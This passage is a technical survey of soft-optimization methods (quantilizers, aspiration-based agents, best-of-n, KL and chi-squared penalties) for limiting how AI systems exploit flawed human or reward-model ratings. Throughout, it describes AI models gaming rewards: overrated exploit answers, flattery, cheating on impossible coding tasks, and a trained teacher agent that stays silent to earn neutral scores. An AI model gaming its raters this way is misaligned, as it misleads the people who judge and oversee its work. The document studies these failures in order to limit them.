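Jobst Heitzig and colleagues instead define "high but not extreme" as a target the user sets. Their project, SatisfIA, develops agents that try to meet this target, called an aspiration, rather than maximize anything. According to *Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024), quantilizers still depend on a utility function that stands in for what people want, and the project hopes to do without one.

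*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) gives the example of a household robot sent to buy apples. The household eats about 21 a week and likes to have 5 in reserve, so if it has x apples left, it asks for 26 − x. More apples are not better, so the robot must make the expected number it buys equal to that target. A satisficer asked for at least that many could buy as many as possible.

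The agent works out the smallest and largest totals it could still reach from each situation. It then picks one action that would fall short of the target and one that would reach or exceed it, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target. If the target is 2.5 apples and the market sells them in packs of three, for example, the agent can buy one pack with probability 5/6 and stay at home with probability 1/6. After each step, it adjusts the target for what remains to be done. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the target if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

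*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. A user could ask for ten apples or oranges in any combination, at no more than one euro each on average. The agent's computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible steps in its model, so it doesn't have to search through every possible plan. Many plans usually meet the target, so the agent can choose more cautious ones.

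An average target needs caution because an agent can meet it by mixing extremes. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer describe a system told to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

The same problem arises with ratings. Suppose ordinary answers average 60 marks and exploits get 100. A system with a target of 80 could return an exploit half the time and an ordinary answer otherwise. If the base policy produces exploits 1 time in 1,000, the 0.1-quantilizer averages about 77.5, and only 1% of its choices are exploits. A target alone doesn't limit how much more common exploits can become, because it doesn't require the agent to stay close to a trusted base policy.

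Aspirations therefore suit tasks where people want a certain amount of something measurable, such as apples. Human approval is a poor fit, because a rating of 80 can come from a good answer or an overrated bad one. The project's proposed safety criteria, which include avoiding novel behaviour and large changes to the environment, might reduce this risk, but they do not guarantee a limit, as the probability cap does.

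Another alternative keeps the highest-rated answers but removes any incentive to seek them. Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a research plan, proposes training an agent with a reward that stops rising once the score reaches a threshold. Like a quantilizer, the agent gains nothing from exceeding the threshold. But because the threshold is a fixed score, the method shares the satisficer's weakness on hard tasks.

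### The measurement that would decide

A developer choosing between trimming and ordinary quantilization for human raters needs to know what share of answers are exploits at each rating percentile. Trimming reduces exploitation if exploits are more common among the discarded answers than in the rest of the group. It raises average true value if the discarded answers are worse on average than the rest.

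The second condition is harder to meet. If ratings follow a bell curve, answers in the top 0.2% are rated on average about 1.4 standard deviations higher than the rest of the top tenth. If each exploit is overrated by ten standard deviations and the rest of the top tenth contains none, discarding the top 0.2% helps only when more than about one in seven of those answers are exploits.

A study could draw 1,000 answers to each of 50 questions from the base policy and rank each question's answers separately, using the ratings the finished system will use. The rankings have to be separate because a quantilizer chooses among answers to the same question, and a pooled ranking would fill the top with answers to easy questions. The top two answers to each question would give 100 answers from the top 0.2%. Experts with more time and better tools than the raters could check these, along with a few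 hundred chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth.

The experiments described earlier don't directly test whether discarding the top 0.2% of answers would remove the exploits. Shapira and colleagues fixed the mix of agreeing and correcting answers in advance, so their scores don't show how often a base policy would produce each. Wen and colleagues recorded whether raters accepted an answer, which doesn't separate the top 0.2% from the other approved answers. Their results do suggest that trimming would have been far too narrow for those tasks. Even before RLHF, raters accepted such a large share of wrong answers that, unless wrong answers were extremely rare, most of the exploits would have been outside the top 0.2%.

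## Best-of-n, KL penalties and hedged selection in language models

Language model developers rarely quantilize. They usually draw several answers and keep the one with the highest rating, or train the model on ratings while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. Both practices limit selection to some extent, so quantilizing is worth its drawbacks only if it controls exploits better than they do.

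### Best-of-n has a cap too

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws. If the base policy gives answer a with probability D(a), then a appears n × D(a) times on average, and the chance that it appears at all can't exceed this average. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

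Best-of-n comes close to this cap only for the highest-rated answers. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's answers that have lower ratings than answer a, assuming no ties. Best-of-n returns a when one of the n draws is a and the other n − 1 have lower ratings, so it multiplies the probability of a by n × u^(n−1). Best-of-10 makes the top answer 10 times as likely, an answer at the 95th percentile 6.3 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer makes all three 10 times as likely.

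The KL divergence of a new policy P from the base policy D is the average, over P's answers, of the natural logarithm of P(a)/D(a), measured in nats. For a 0.1-quantilizer this ratio is always 10, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The last column of the table is again based on the assumptions that 1 answer in 1,000 is an exploit and that exploits get the highest ratings.

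| Method | Cap | Average percentile of choices | KL divergence (nats) | Exploits among choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 90.9 | 1.40 | 1% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 95 | 2.30 | 1% |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 95 | 2.00 | 1.9% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9 | 5.91 | 63% |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 1,000 | 99.95 | 6.91 | 100% |

At a cap of 10, the quantilizer gets higher ratings than best-of-10, as the optimality theorem implies. But it moves further from the base policy in KL divergence, because every answer it returns has become ten times as likely. Best-of-10 returns an answer from below the 90th percentile 35% of the time, and the probabilities of those answers have risen less or even fallen. Best-of-19 matches the quantilizer's average percentile with a smaller KL divergence, but nearly doubles the possible number of exploits. Best-of-n is therefore better for limiting average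 movement, and the quantilizer is better for guarding against a rare and serious exploit.

Best-of-n with a small n is already a mild defence. But developers with more computing power tend to raise n, which also raises the cap on how often exploits are chosen. A quantilizer can draw 1,000 answers and keep q at 0.1, so exploits stay at about 1% of its choices.

Huang and colleagues analyse this double role of n by comparing best-of-n with a better policy. Their upper limit on the shortfall is the sum of two terms. One is roughly proportional to 1/n, because a larger draw is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall is roughly that error to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 gives a shortfall of about 0.01, ten times what the best possible method could achieve.

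Their result is more favourable to best-of-n when the better policy itself obeys a cap. Best-of-n then does almost as well as any method could, if n is the cap times a logarithmic factor. A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of 10, which suggests that best-of-n with a few dozen answers could compete with it. The developer would still have to find a suitable n for each kind of question and resist raising it.

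### What a KL penalty limits

In RLHF, developers commonly train the model to maximize

average rating − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Some adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the main purpose of the penalty as limiting the damage from reward-model errors. The reward model should be most reliable on answers like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the trained model near them.

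But KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a rare answer far more common while barely increasing the divergence. Suppose the base policy gives some exploit once in a million answers, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The exploit is now 10,000 times as likely, but if nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-10 has a larger divergence, 1.40 nats, but can't make any answer more than 10 times as likely.

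The next table compares three limits, each set at the value a 0.1-quantilizer reaches. Chi-squared divergence is the average of the square of P(a)/D(a) − 1 under the base policy. Each entry is the largest share of exploits a policy could return without breaking the limit.

| Limit | Exploits start at 1 in 1,000 | Exploits start at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No answer more than 10 times as likely | 1% | 0.001% |
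| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.30 nats | 43% | 20% |

Making exploits a thousand times rarer in the base policy makes their worst-case probability a thousand times lower under the probability cap, but only halves it under the KL limit. A developer who has worked hard to make exploits rare therefore gets much less protection from a KL limit than from a cap.

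Whether training reaches these extremes depends on the ratings. The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights an answer with rating U by e^(U/β). Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is an exploit rated 10, and all the others are rated 5. With β = 1, exploits rise to 13% of answers. Halving the penalty to β = 0.5 raises them to 96%, so a developer who does this in the hope of slightly better answers could get mostly exploits.

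### Errors with heavy tails

The central result of *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns ratings that are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts. The errors in these ratings have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Some errors are so large that a tiny share of them can dominate the average, whereas a policy would have to change a lot for the extreme values of a bell curve to matter.

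Suppose the base policy's chance of giving an answer overrated by more than t points is 1/t³. A new policy could behave like the base policy 99% of the time and return answers overrated by more than 1,000 points the other 1%. This raises the average rating by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead returns answers overrated by more than 100,000 points once in 10,000 times, the average rating still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats.

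Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of ratings with a finite average, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average rating while its KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero. If true value is light-tailed, the policy ends up no better than the base policy, because almost all its answers are the ordinary ones. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Such policies can score extremely well under a KL penalty, though ordinary training might not find them.

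If ratings are light-tailed, the KL divergence limits how far a policy can raise the average rating. For a bell curve, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, which gives a limit of about 1.7 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

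Researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments with two open reward models, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The score distributions mostly looked like bell curves. Only Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous, and such strings are a poor guide to what a chat model would write.

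They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model would almost never produce it. Using the string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find exploits that require less divergence. The experiment had no measure of true value, so it measured Starling's scores rather than its errors.

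The result matters less for ratings that come directly from people. A five-star scale has a maximum, so its ratings can't have heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The more likely danger with such ratings is a common exploit with a modestly inflated rating. The previous table shows how much of this exploitation a KL limit allows.

Kwa and colleagues also analyse accepting any answer rated above a threshold, which is very similar to quantilizing. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually makes the accepted answers no better on average than the base policy's. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore do no better on average than the base policy. Its cap would still rule out the policies in the example above, which make some answers at least ten million times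 as likely.

### Squaring the ratio

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan favour a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. This divergence squares P(a)/D(a), so the penalty is large when a policy turns a very rare answer into a merely uncommon one. The policy that returns hugely overrated answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. When it shifts to more extreme and rarer answers, its KL divergence falls while its chi-squared divergence rises to about 10 million.

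Laidlaw and colleagues' second change, for agents that take many steps, is to compare how often two policies reach each situation, since small differences between individual actions can add up to very different outcomes. According to Kwa and colleagues, KL divergence has the same weakness when it is applied to visits to situations instead of actions.

The earlier limit on a quantilizer's loss, based on root-mean-square error, extends to other policies. The average error under a new policy is at most the base policy's root-mean-square error times the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. This factor is 3.2 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 2.3 for best-of-10.

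Which method has the better guarantee depends on what the developer knows about the rating error. If ratings follow a bell curve, the quantilizer's choices average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and those of best-of-10 average 1.54. If the developer knows only the average absolute error, either method could lose up to ten times that amount, so the quantilizer has the better guarantee. If the developer knows the root-mean-square error, best-of-10 has the better guarantee once that error exceeds about a quarter of a standard deviation, as it probably does when humans rate difficult work.

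Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a way of selecting answers without further training, which they call InferenceTimePessimism. It has three steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of (score − λ)/β is one, counting scores below λ as zero.
3. Draw answers again and accept each with a probability proportional to (score − λ)/β, never accepting one that scores below λ. Return the first accepted answer.

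In the ideal case, an answer above the threshold becomes (score − λ)/β times as likely. Like a quantilizer, the method discards everything below a threshold, but it still gives more weight to higher scores among the remaining answers. This weight grows linearly with the score, so no answer can become more than roughly R/β times as likely, where R is the range of the scores. Under a KL penalty, the increase can be exponential in R/β.

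In the example with ratings of 5 and 10, the chi-squared method returns exploits 0.6% of the time when β = 1 and 1.1% when β = 0.5, compared with 13% and 96% under the KL penalty. The same β produces different amounts of selection under the two penalties, so it is more useful to compare how quickly the exploit rate rises when the developer halves β.

### When more selection makes answers worse

Researchers saw the effect of too much selection before they had much theory for it. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a fixed "gold" reward model as the truth and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As they selected harder for high scores from the imitations, the gold score at first rose and then fell. Much of the later research on what they called overoptimization grew out of this work, including the practice of using one model to judge another.

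*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a theorem about the shape of this curve for several methods in which a single setting controls the strength of selection, such as n in best-of-n. The paper claims that as this setting increases, average true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. It also calls reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem allows quality to keep rising.

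The theorem also seems to need an assumption that the paper leaves out. The paper claims at most one turning point for any true quality that is bounded and never negative. This seems to fail if the lowest-rated 90% of answers have a true value of 0.5, the next 9% are worth 1, and the top 1% are exploits worth 0, except for the highest-rated 0.01%, which are genuinely excellent and worth 1.

| n | Average true value of best-of-n |
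|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

True value rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The conclusion should hold if true value rises and falls at most once as the ratings increase. But it is too strong for ratings with several kinds of error, such as the mixture of flattery and invented evidence considered earlier.

The paper introduces another selection rule, Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. The system picks a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, draws that many answers and returns the highest-rated. With μ = 9, it draws ten answers on average. Its choices then have an average percentile of 90.1 and a KL divergence of 1.32 nats, both slightly below best-of-10. The cap is μ + 1, or 10 in this case, the same as for best-of-10.

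Best-of-Poisson is attractive because it closely approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. If the developer first converts ratings to percentiles, the KL divergences of the two policies differ by at most 0.007 nats when their average percentiles are equal. The conversion also removes the KL-penalized policy's most dangerous feature, its sensitivity to extreme ratings, because an exploit rated a million points above every other answer then has a percentile barely higher than the next answer's.

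The paper also gives a procedure, HedgeTune, for choosing how hard to select. The developer needs a sample of answers with both ratings and true scores. Increasing n slightly moves probability from answers rated below a certain percentile, about the 90.5th for n = 10, to answers rated above it. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the gains and losses in true quality from this shift cancel out. If true quality has several turning points as n increases, HedgeTune may find the wrong one.

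HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher ratings. A temperature setting controls how much the ratings affect the choice, from not at all to always picking the top-rated answer. Soft best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it can only pick from the n answers drawn.

The paper also has a more realistic experiment than the artificial test described earlier, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The true score came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The ratings came from much smaller reward models, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When the true score rose and then fell as selection on the ratings got stronger,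 tuning found the peak. In some runs the ratings conflicted with the true score from the start, and the best setting was to ignore them and use the base policy.

### Two tests of pessimism

Huang and colleagues compared their chi-squared method with best-of-n on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU). They generated 20,000 answers to each question, used four reward models as raters and checked the answers against an answer key. The results below are for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 draws for best-of-n. Each entry gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base policy, first for the chi-squared method and then for best-of-n.

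| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The chi-squared method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, and it had the advantage of using the best β for each case. It clearly helped on school mathematics with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n made the answers worse than no selection at all. With a good reward model, even 8,192 draws did little harm. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tests favoured best-of-n, because every correct answer gets the same score, and best-of-n is close to optimal under such scoring.

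*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that penalizing all departures from the base policy is too conservative, since some unusual answers are better. Its method instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network's predictions should be less accurate for unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts the prediction error from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest adjusted score.

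The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy, OASST as the reward model and up to 512 answers per question. The researchers trained the predictor only on school mathematics, so competition mathematics and the mixed problems of BIG-Bench Hard tested it on unfamiliar material. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
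|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Too much selection caused the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard, from 17.3% to 1.7%. The penalty prevented most of the damage, but ignoring the reward model worked even better. The same was true of competition mathematics. On hard questions, the gain came from returning typical answers, and the reward model made results worse.

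The paper's headline gain of 15.5% on school mathematics compares the new method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. With both at n = 512, accuracy is 71.5% for the reward model and 81.1% for the new method, a relative gain of about 13%. The paper also says the improvement continues at every n tested, though its table shows accuracy falling by 1.5 points from the peak.

This penalty addresses a different problem from rater error. One answer in the paper ranked first out of 1,000 for its long explanation, even though its result was wrong. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because it didn't follow the required format. A persuasive wrong answer in the usual format would look familiar and keep its rating. The cap doesn't help either, because the system still picks the best of 512 answers after adjusting the scores, which can make an exploit up to 512 times as likely.

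### Ties at the top

Quantilizers ignore differences in rating above their threshold. A developer could get a similar effect by making the ratings coarser, so that many answers tie for the top rating.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give a reason to do this that is unrelated to quantilizing. Reward models often assign different scores to equally good answers, which the paper calls oversensitivity. For example, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct answers when a model is asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model, Skywork V1, scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. Training on such scores can teach a model to optimize for differences that don't matter.

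The paper's remedy is to group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. The researchers run the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of the model's units each time, to see how much the score varies. They group answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other, then replace each score with its group's rank. The method made training about 15% slower.

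On a benchmark with several correct answers per question, grouping increased how often Skywork V1 rated equally good answers as equal, from 42.4% to 52.5%. The model still ranked a better answer above a worse one 97.4% of the time, down from 99.2%. Another reward model, GRM, rated equally good answers as equal 78.5% of the time with grouping, up from 41.4%, but ranked better answers above worse ones only 82.6% of the time, down from 97.0%.

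Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without grouping, using four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three tests with checkable answers. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation and worsened none by that much. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with only three runs per setting. In one case, a single failed run lowered the average from 51.6% to 33.4%, but the runs varied so widely that the drop counted as no change.

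Coarse ratings can make a maximizer behave like a quantilizer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the base policy's answers is an exploit, and a tenth of its answers, including every exploit, tie for the top rating. A system that draws 5,000 answers and breaks ties at random returns an exploit about 1% of the time, as a 0.1-quantilizer would. If the exploits were rated above all other answers instead, it would return one over 99% of the time.

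Coarse ratings also give the KL penalty a cap it otherwise lacks on how much more likely an answer can become, at least in the ideal case. If answers can only pass or fail, the penalized policy makes every passing answer more likely by the same factor. When a share s of the base policy's answers pass, this factor can't exceed 1/s, however small β is.

Both results depend on exploits sharing the top group with many honest answers. A quantilizer ensures this as far as it can by fixing the group's share of the base policy's probability. Grouping by score doesn't fix that share, so exploits that score well above every honest answer may form a group of their own. In that case, coarser scores fail just as a satisficer does on a hard task.

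One test in the paper shows that ties can be unreliable. The researchers trained reward models mainly on whether answers followed instructions, but mixed in some preferences for hedging words such as "possibly". Training a language model on the raw scores made it hedge constantly and follow instructions less well. Grouping limited the hedging. Clipping, which caps the most extreme scores at a common limit and so creates ties at the top, worked well when hedging made up 10% of the preferences but failed badly at 20%.

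To get the quantilizer's guarantee from coarse ratings, a developer should therefore set the top group by its share of the base policy's answers. Measuring that share on a model in training would not be enough, because training has already changed the model's answers.

### What has been tested on people

These experiments differ in what they count as the truth, which affects how much they reveal about human raters.

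| Work | Source of ratings | Standard of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward models | Another reward model |
| *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* | Reward models | An artificial rule, or another reward model |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward models | Answer keys |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Reward model | Answer keys |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Reward models | Benchmark labels and checkable answers |
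| Wen and colleagues | Live human raters | Answer keys and program tests |

An experiment that uses one reward model as the ground truth for another can measure only how far the two disagree. AlpacaRM was trained on human preferences, so it may reproduce people's mistakes, and an experiment that relies on it could count a flattering answer as a success.

Answer keys avoid this problem because a wrong answer is still wrong even if people like it. But the ratings in those experiments came from reward models. When best-of-n chose a wrong answer, the reward model may have made a mistake no person would make, or reproduced one that people commonly make. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

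Wen and colleagues used live raters, but they tested ordinary RLHF and did not compare it with any form of capped selection. Repeated searches have found no published test of a quantilizer against live human raters. The evidence that quantilizing protects people from their own mistakes therefore consists of the mathematical guarantee and experiments with automatic raters.

The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. For each problem in Wen and colleagues' programming task, researchers could draw 1,000 programs from a model not yet trained on ratings and rank them with a reward model that predicts human verdicts. They would then select programs by four methods: random choice, best-of-10, a 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-1,000. Raters would judge each selected program under a time limit, without knowing which method chose it, and a full set of tests would show which of the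 accepted programs were faulty.

If 1% of the quantilizer's programs and 10% of a maximizer's fooled the raters, judging about 100 programs per method would usually reveal the difference. Distinguishing the quantilizer from best-of-10 would take far more programs, since the two have the same cap and would probably produce similar numbers of exploits. That comparison matters most to a developer who already uses best-of-n with a small n, because it would show whether the quantilizer's extra gain in ratings also reflects a gain in true value.

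## When exploits are already common in the base policy

The ε/q limit is useful only if the base policy's exploit rate ε is low. If 5% of a base policy's answers exploit the raters, a 0.1-quantilizer may exploit them half the time, and a 0.05-quantilizer may do so every time, like a maximizer.

A larger q restores some protection but removes most of the improvement in ratings. The table assumes that the developer tolerates exploits in at most 10% of choices and that ratings follow a bell curve.

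| Exploits in the base policy | Smallest acceptable q | Gain in average rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2.67 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |

If more than 10% of the base policy's answers are exploits, even imitating it breaks the developer's limit.

Rates this high are realistic on hard tasks. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters accepted 30% to 47% of wrong answers before RLHF. If half of a model's answers are wrong and raters accept them at those rates, 15% to 23% of all its answers are exploits.

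Selection can still help in such a case, although the guarantee gives no useful protection. Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A quantilizer that samples from the accepted answers is right 67% of the time, up from 50%. But exploits, the wrong answers that raters accept, rise from 20% of answers to 33% and make up all of the quantilizer's errors.

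### Four possible base policies

Recorded human behaviour is the base policy closest to Taylor's original idea. But people also flatter and mislead each other, and no published study seems to measure how often ordinary human answers get high ratings because the rater made a mistake. The rate must depend on who is writing and why, since sales staff have more reason to mislead than encyclopedia editors. Records rarely contain many answers to the same question, and a 0.1-quantilizer needs at least ten to choose from.

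A model trained to imitate people can supply as many answers as the developer wants, but it reproduces people's misleading answers at roughly the rate they occur in its training data. It may also add misleading answers that no person would give.

A pretrained language model has been trained only to predict text, so its training has not rewarded approval. But its training text includes advertising, propaganda and fiction about deceptive machines, and the prompt affects which of these it imitates. Recent studies have mostly measured flattery and deception in finished chatbots, so they provide little evidence about pretrained models.

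A model already trained on ratings gives better answers, but it is the riskiest choice of base policy. *Machine Bullshit* found in 2025 that RLHF made misleading rhetoric more common. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 figures for impossible coding tasks that include a 45% cheating rate. At that rate, even a 0.5-quantilizer could cheat 90% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a description of the user raised inappropriate agreement by seven points, which implies an average rate of at least 7% with the description. A 0.1-quantilizer could then agree inappropriately 70% of the time if raters like those answers.

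These figures come from tasks that provoke bad behaviour, and rates on other tasks may be far lower, as they were for Williams and colleagues' starting model. A developer therefore needs to measure the rate separately for each kind of task.

### Measuring a rate too small to see

Inspecting the quantilizer's choices takes less work than inspecting the base policy's answers. If experts find no exploits in 300 answers from a 0.1-quantilizer, the developer can be about 95% confident that the quantilizer's exploit rate is below 1%. The earlier check needed 3,000 base-policy answers to give the same assurance. But the quantilizer result applies only to the ratings and the q used in the test, while a measurement of the base policy remains valid if either changes.

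With a language model, the developer can also estimate how often a rare event happens by working in stages. If 1 answer in 100 invents a source, and 1 in 50 continuations from that point becomes a convincing falsehood, then 1 answer in 5,000 contains an exploit of this kind. A few hundred samples at each stage give a rough estimate, whereas ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands.

Developers can also estimate the base policy's exploit rate by prompting the model to mislead. They then weight each exploit by its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the misleading prompt. If half the prompted answers are exploits and their average weight is 0.0002, the base policy's rate is about 1 in 10,000. The estimate will usually be too low, because it misses exploits that the prompt rarely produces. The weights also vary enormously for long texts.

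Training can give a lower bound on the base policy's exploit rate. If a trained policy always exploits the raters and its KL divergence from the base policy is K nats, that rate is at least e^(−K).

### Jermyn's case against generative models

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn starts from the problem that nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution explicitly. The natural substitute is a generative model, which produces new examples of whatever it learned from, as a language model does with text. The model would be trained on human behaviour and asked how a good person would do the task. But people who wrongly think they are good also fit that prompt, and the model may imitate one of them.

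A single sample is about as capable as the person it imitates. To get a more capable answer, the developer can ask the model to imitate an extremely capable person, or draw many answers and keep the best. Jermyn argues that both methods add danger along with ability. The model might play a biologist whose valuable invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Under stronger selection, it might play a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Asking for unusual people also weakens any guarantee based on human writing, because an unlikely prompt already amounts to a very small q, as Ryan Carey (2021) argues in *RyanCarey's Shortform*.

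Jermyn's other argument is about cost. Drawing 1,000 answers adds only about ten bits of selection, and he expects the same computing power to achieve more in a bigger model trained for longer. (His procedure keeps the best of 1/q answers, so it is strictly best-of-n, with the same cap.)

Whether Jermyn is right depends on how exploit rates change with model size. Suppose a model solves 1% of tasks and exploits its raters on 0.1%. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise these rates to at most 10% and 1%. A larger model that solves 30% of tasks without selection is better on both counts if it exploits raters on less than 1%. If it is also more persuasive and exploits them on 3%, the quantilizer is less capable but safer. Jermyn's post has no measurements that would settle this.

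The commenter who defended quantilizers as safer than score-maximizing systems partly agreed with him, and expected unsafe training data, a problem with the base policy, to matter more than the statistical tradeoff between safety and selection.

The guarantee needs a limit only on the average harm under the base policy, although another commenter said it needs a limit on the hidden harm of each action. Jermyn doubted that useful limits on each action's harm exist, and the same doubt applies to the average, because a catastrophe of unknown probability could dominate it.

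A third reply is that some quantilizers need less computation because they don't have to draw and discard many answers. When recorded behaviour comes with rewards, as in a video game, a developer can train a model to predict actions from rewards and then ask it for actions with rewards in the top 5%. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a similar method as a quantilizer. That method aims for a percentile of past rewards. But text from the internet rarely comes with rewards, and the model has few examples of the highest rewards to learn from.

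### What an imitator cannot rule out

A policy that stays close to a learned imitator can still behave in ways that the people being imitated never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the imitator's training, which heavily penalizes giving low probability to something people did but barely penalizes giving a little probability to something they never do.

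An imitator might therefore match people closely and still, once in 1,000 answers, produce an exploit that no person would use. A 0.1-quantilizer over this imitator can return the exploit 1% of the time. The cap limits the increase relative to the imitator, but not relative to people, whose rate is zero.

The paper's main theorem is about KL limits. It assumes an idealized imitator that considers every program that could explain what people do and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that describes people's behaviour, a slightly longer one describes people who behave identically until some unprecedented event and then do whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can be used to distinguish the two programs.

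If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the imitator assigns this switch in behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). An agent can wait for the event, make the switch and stay within about Δ bits of the imitator for the rest of its lifetime. More training data barely helps, because the agent needs only one simple event that has not happened before. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

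A cap with a moderate q is less exposed to this problem than a loose KL limit. With Δ = 20, the minimum probability is about one in a million, so a KL limit of 14 nats would let the agent switch every time. If the imitator's probability is at that minimum, a 0.1-quantilizer choosing among whole courses of action would switch at most about ten times in a million.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a sentiment model rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's base policy. The researchers allowed the agent a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

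With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which each earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns, since continuing the silence added little once it had begun. With 10 nats, the teacher managed to stay silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents in 85%.

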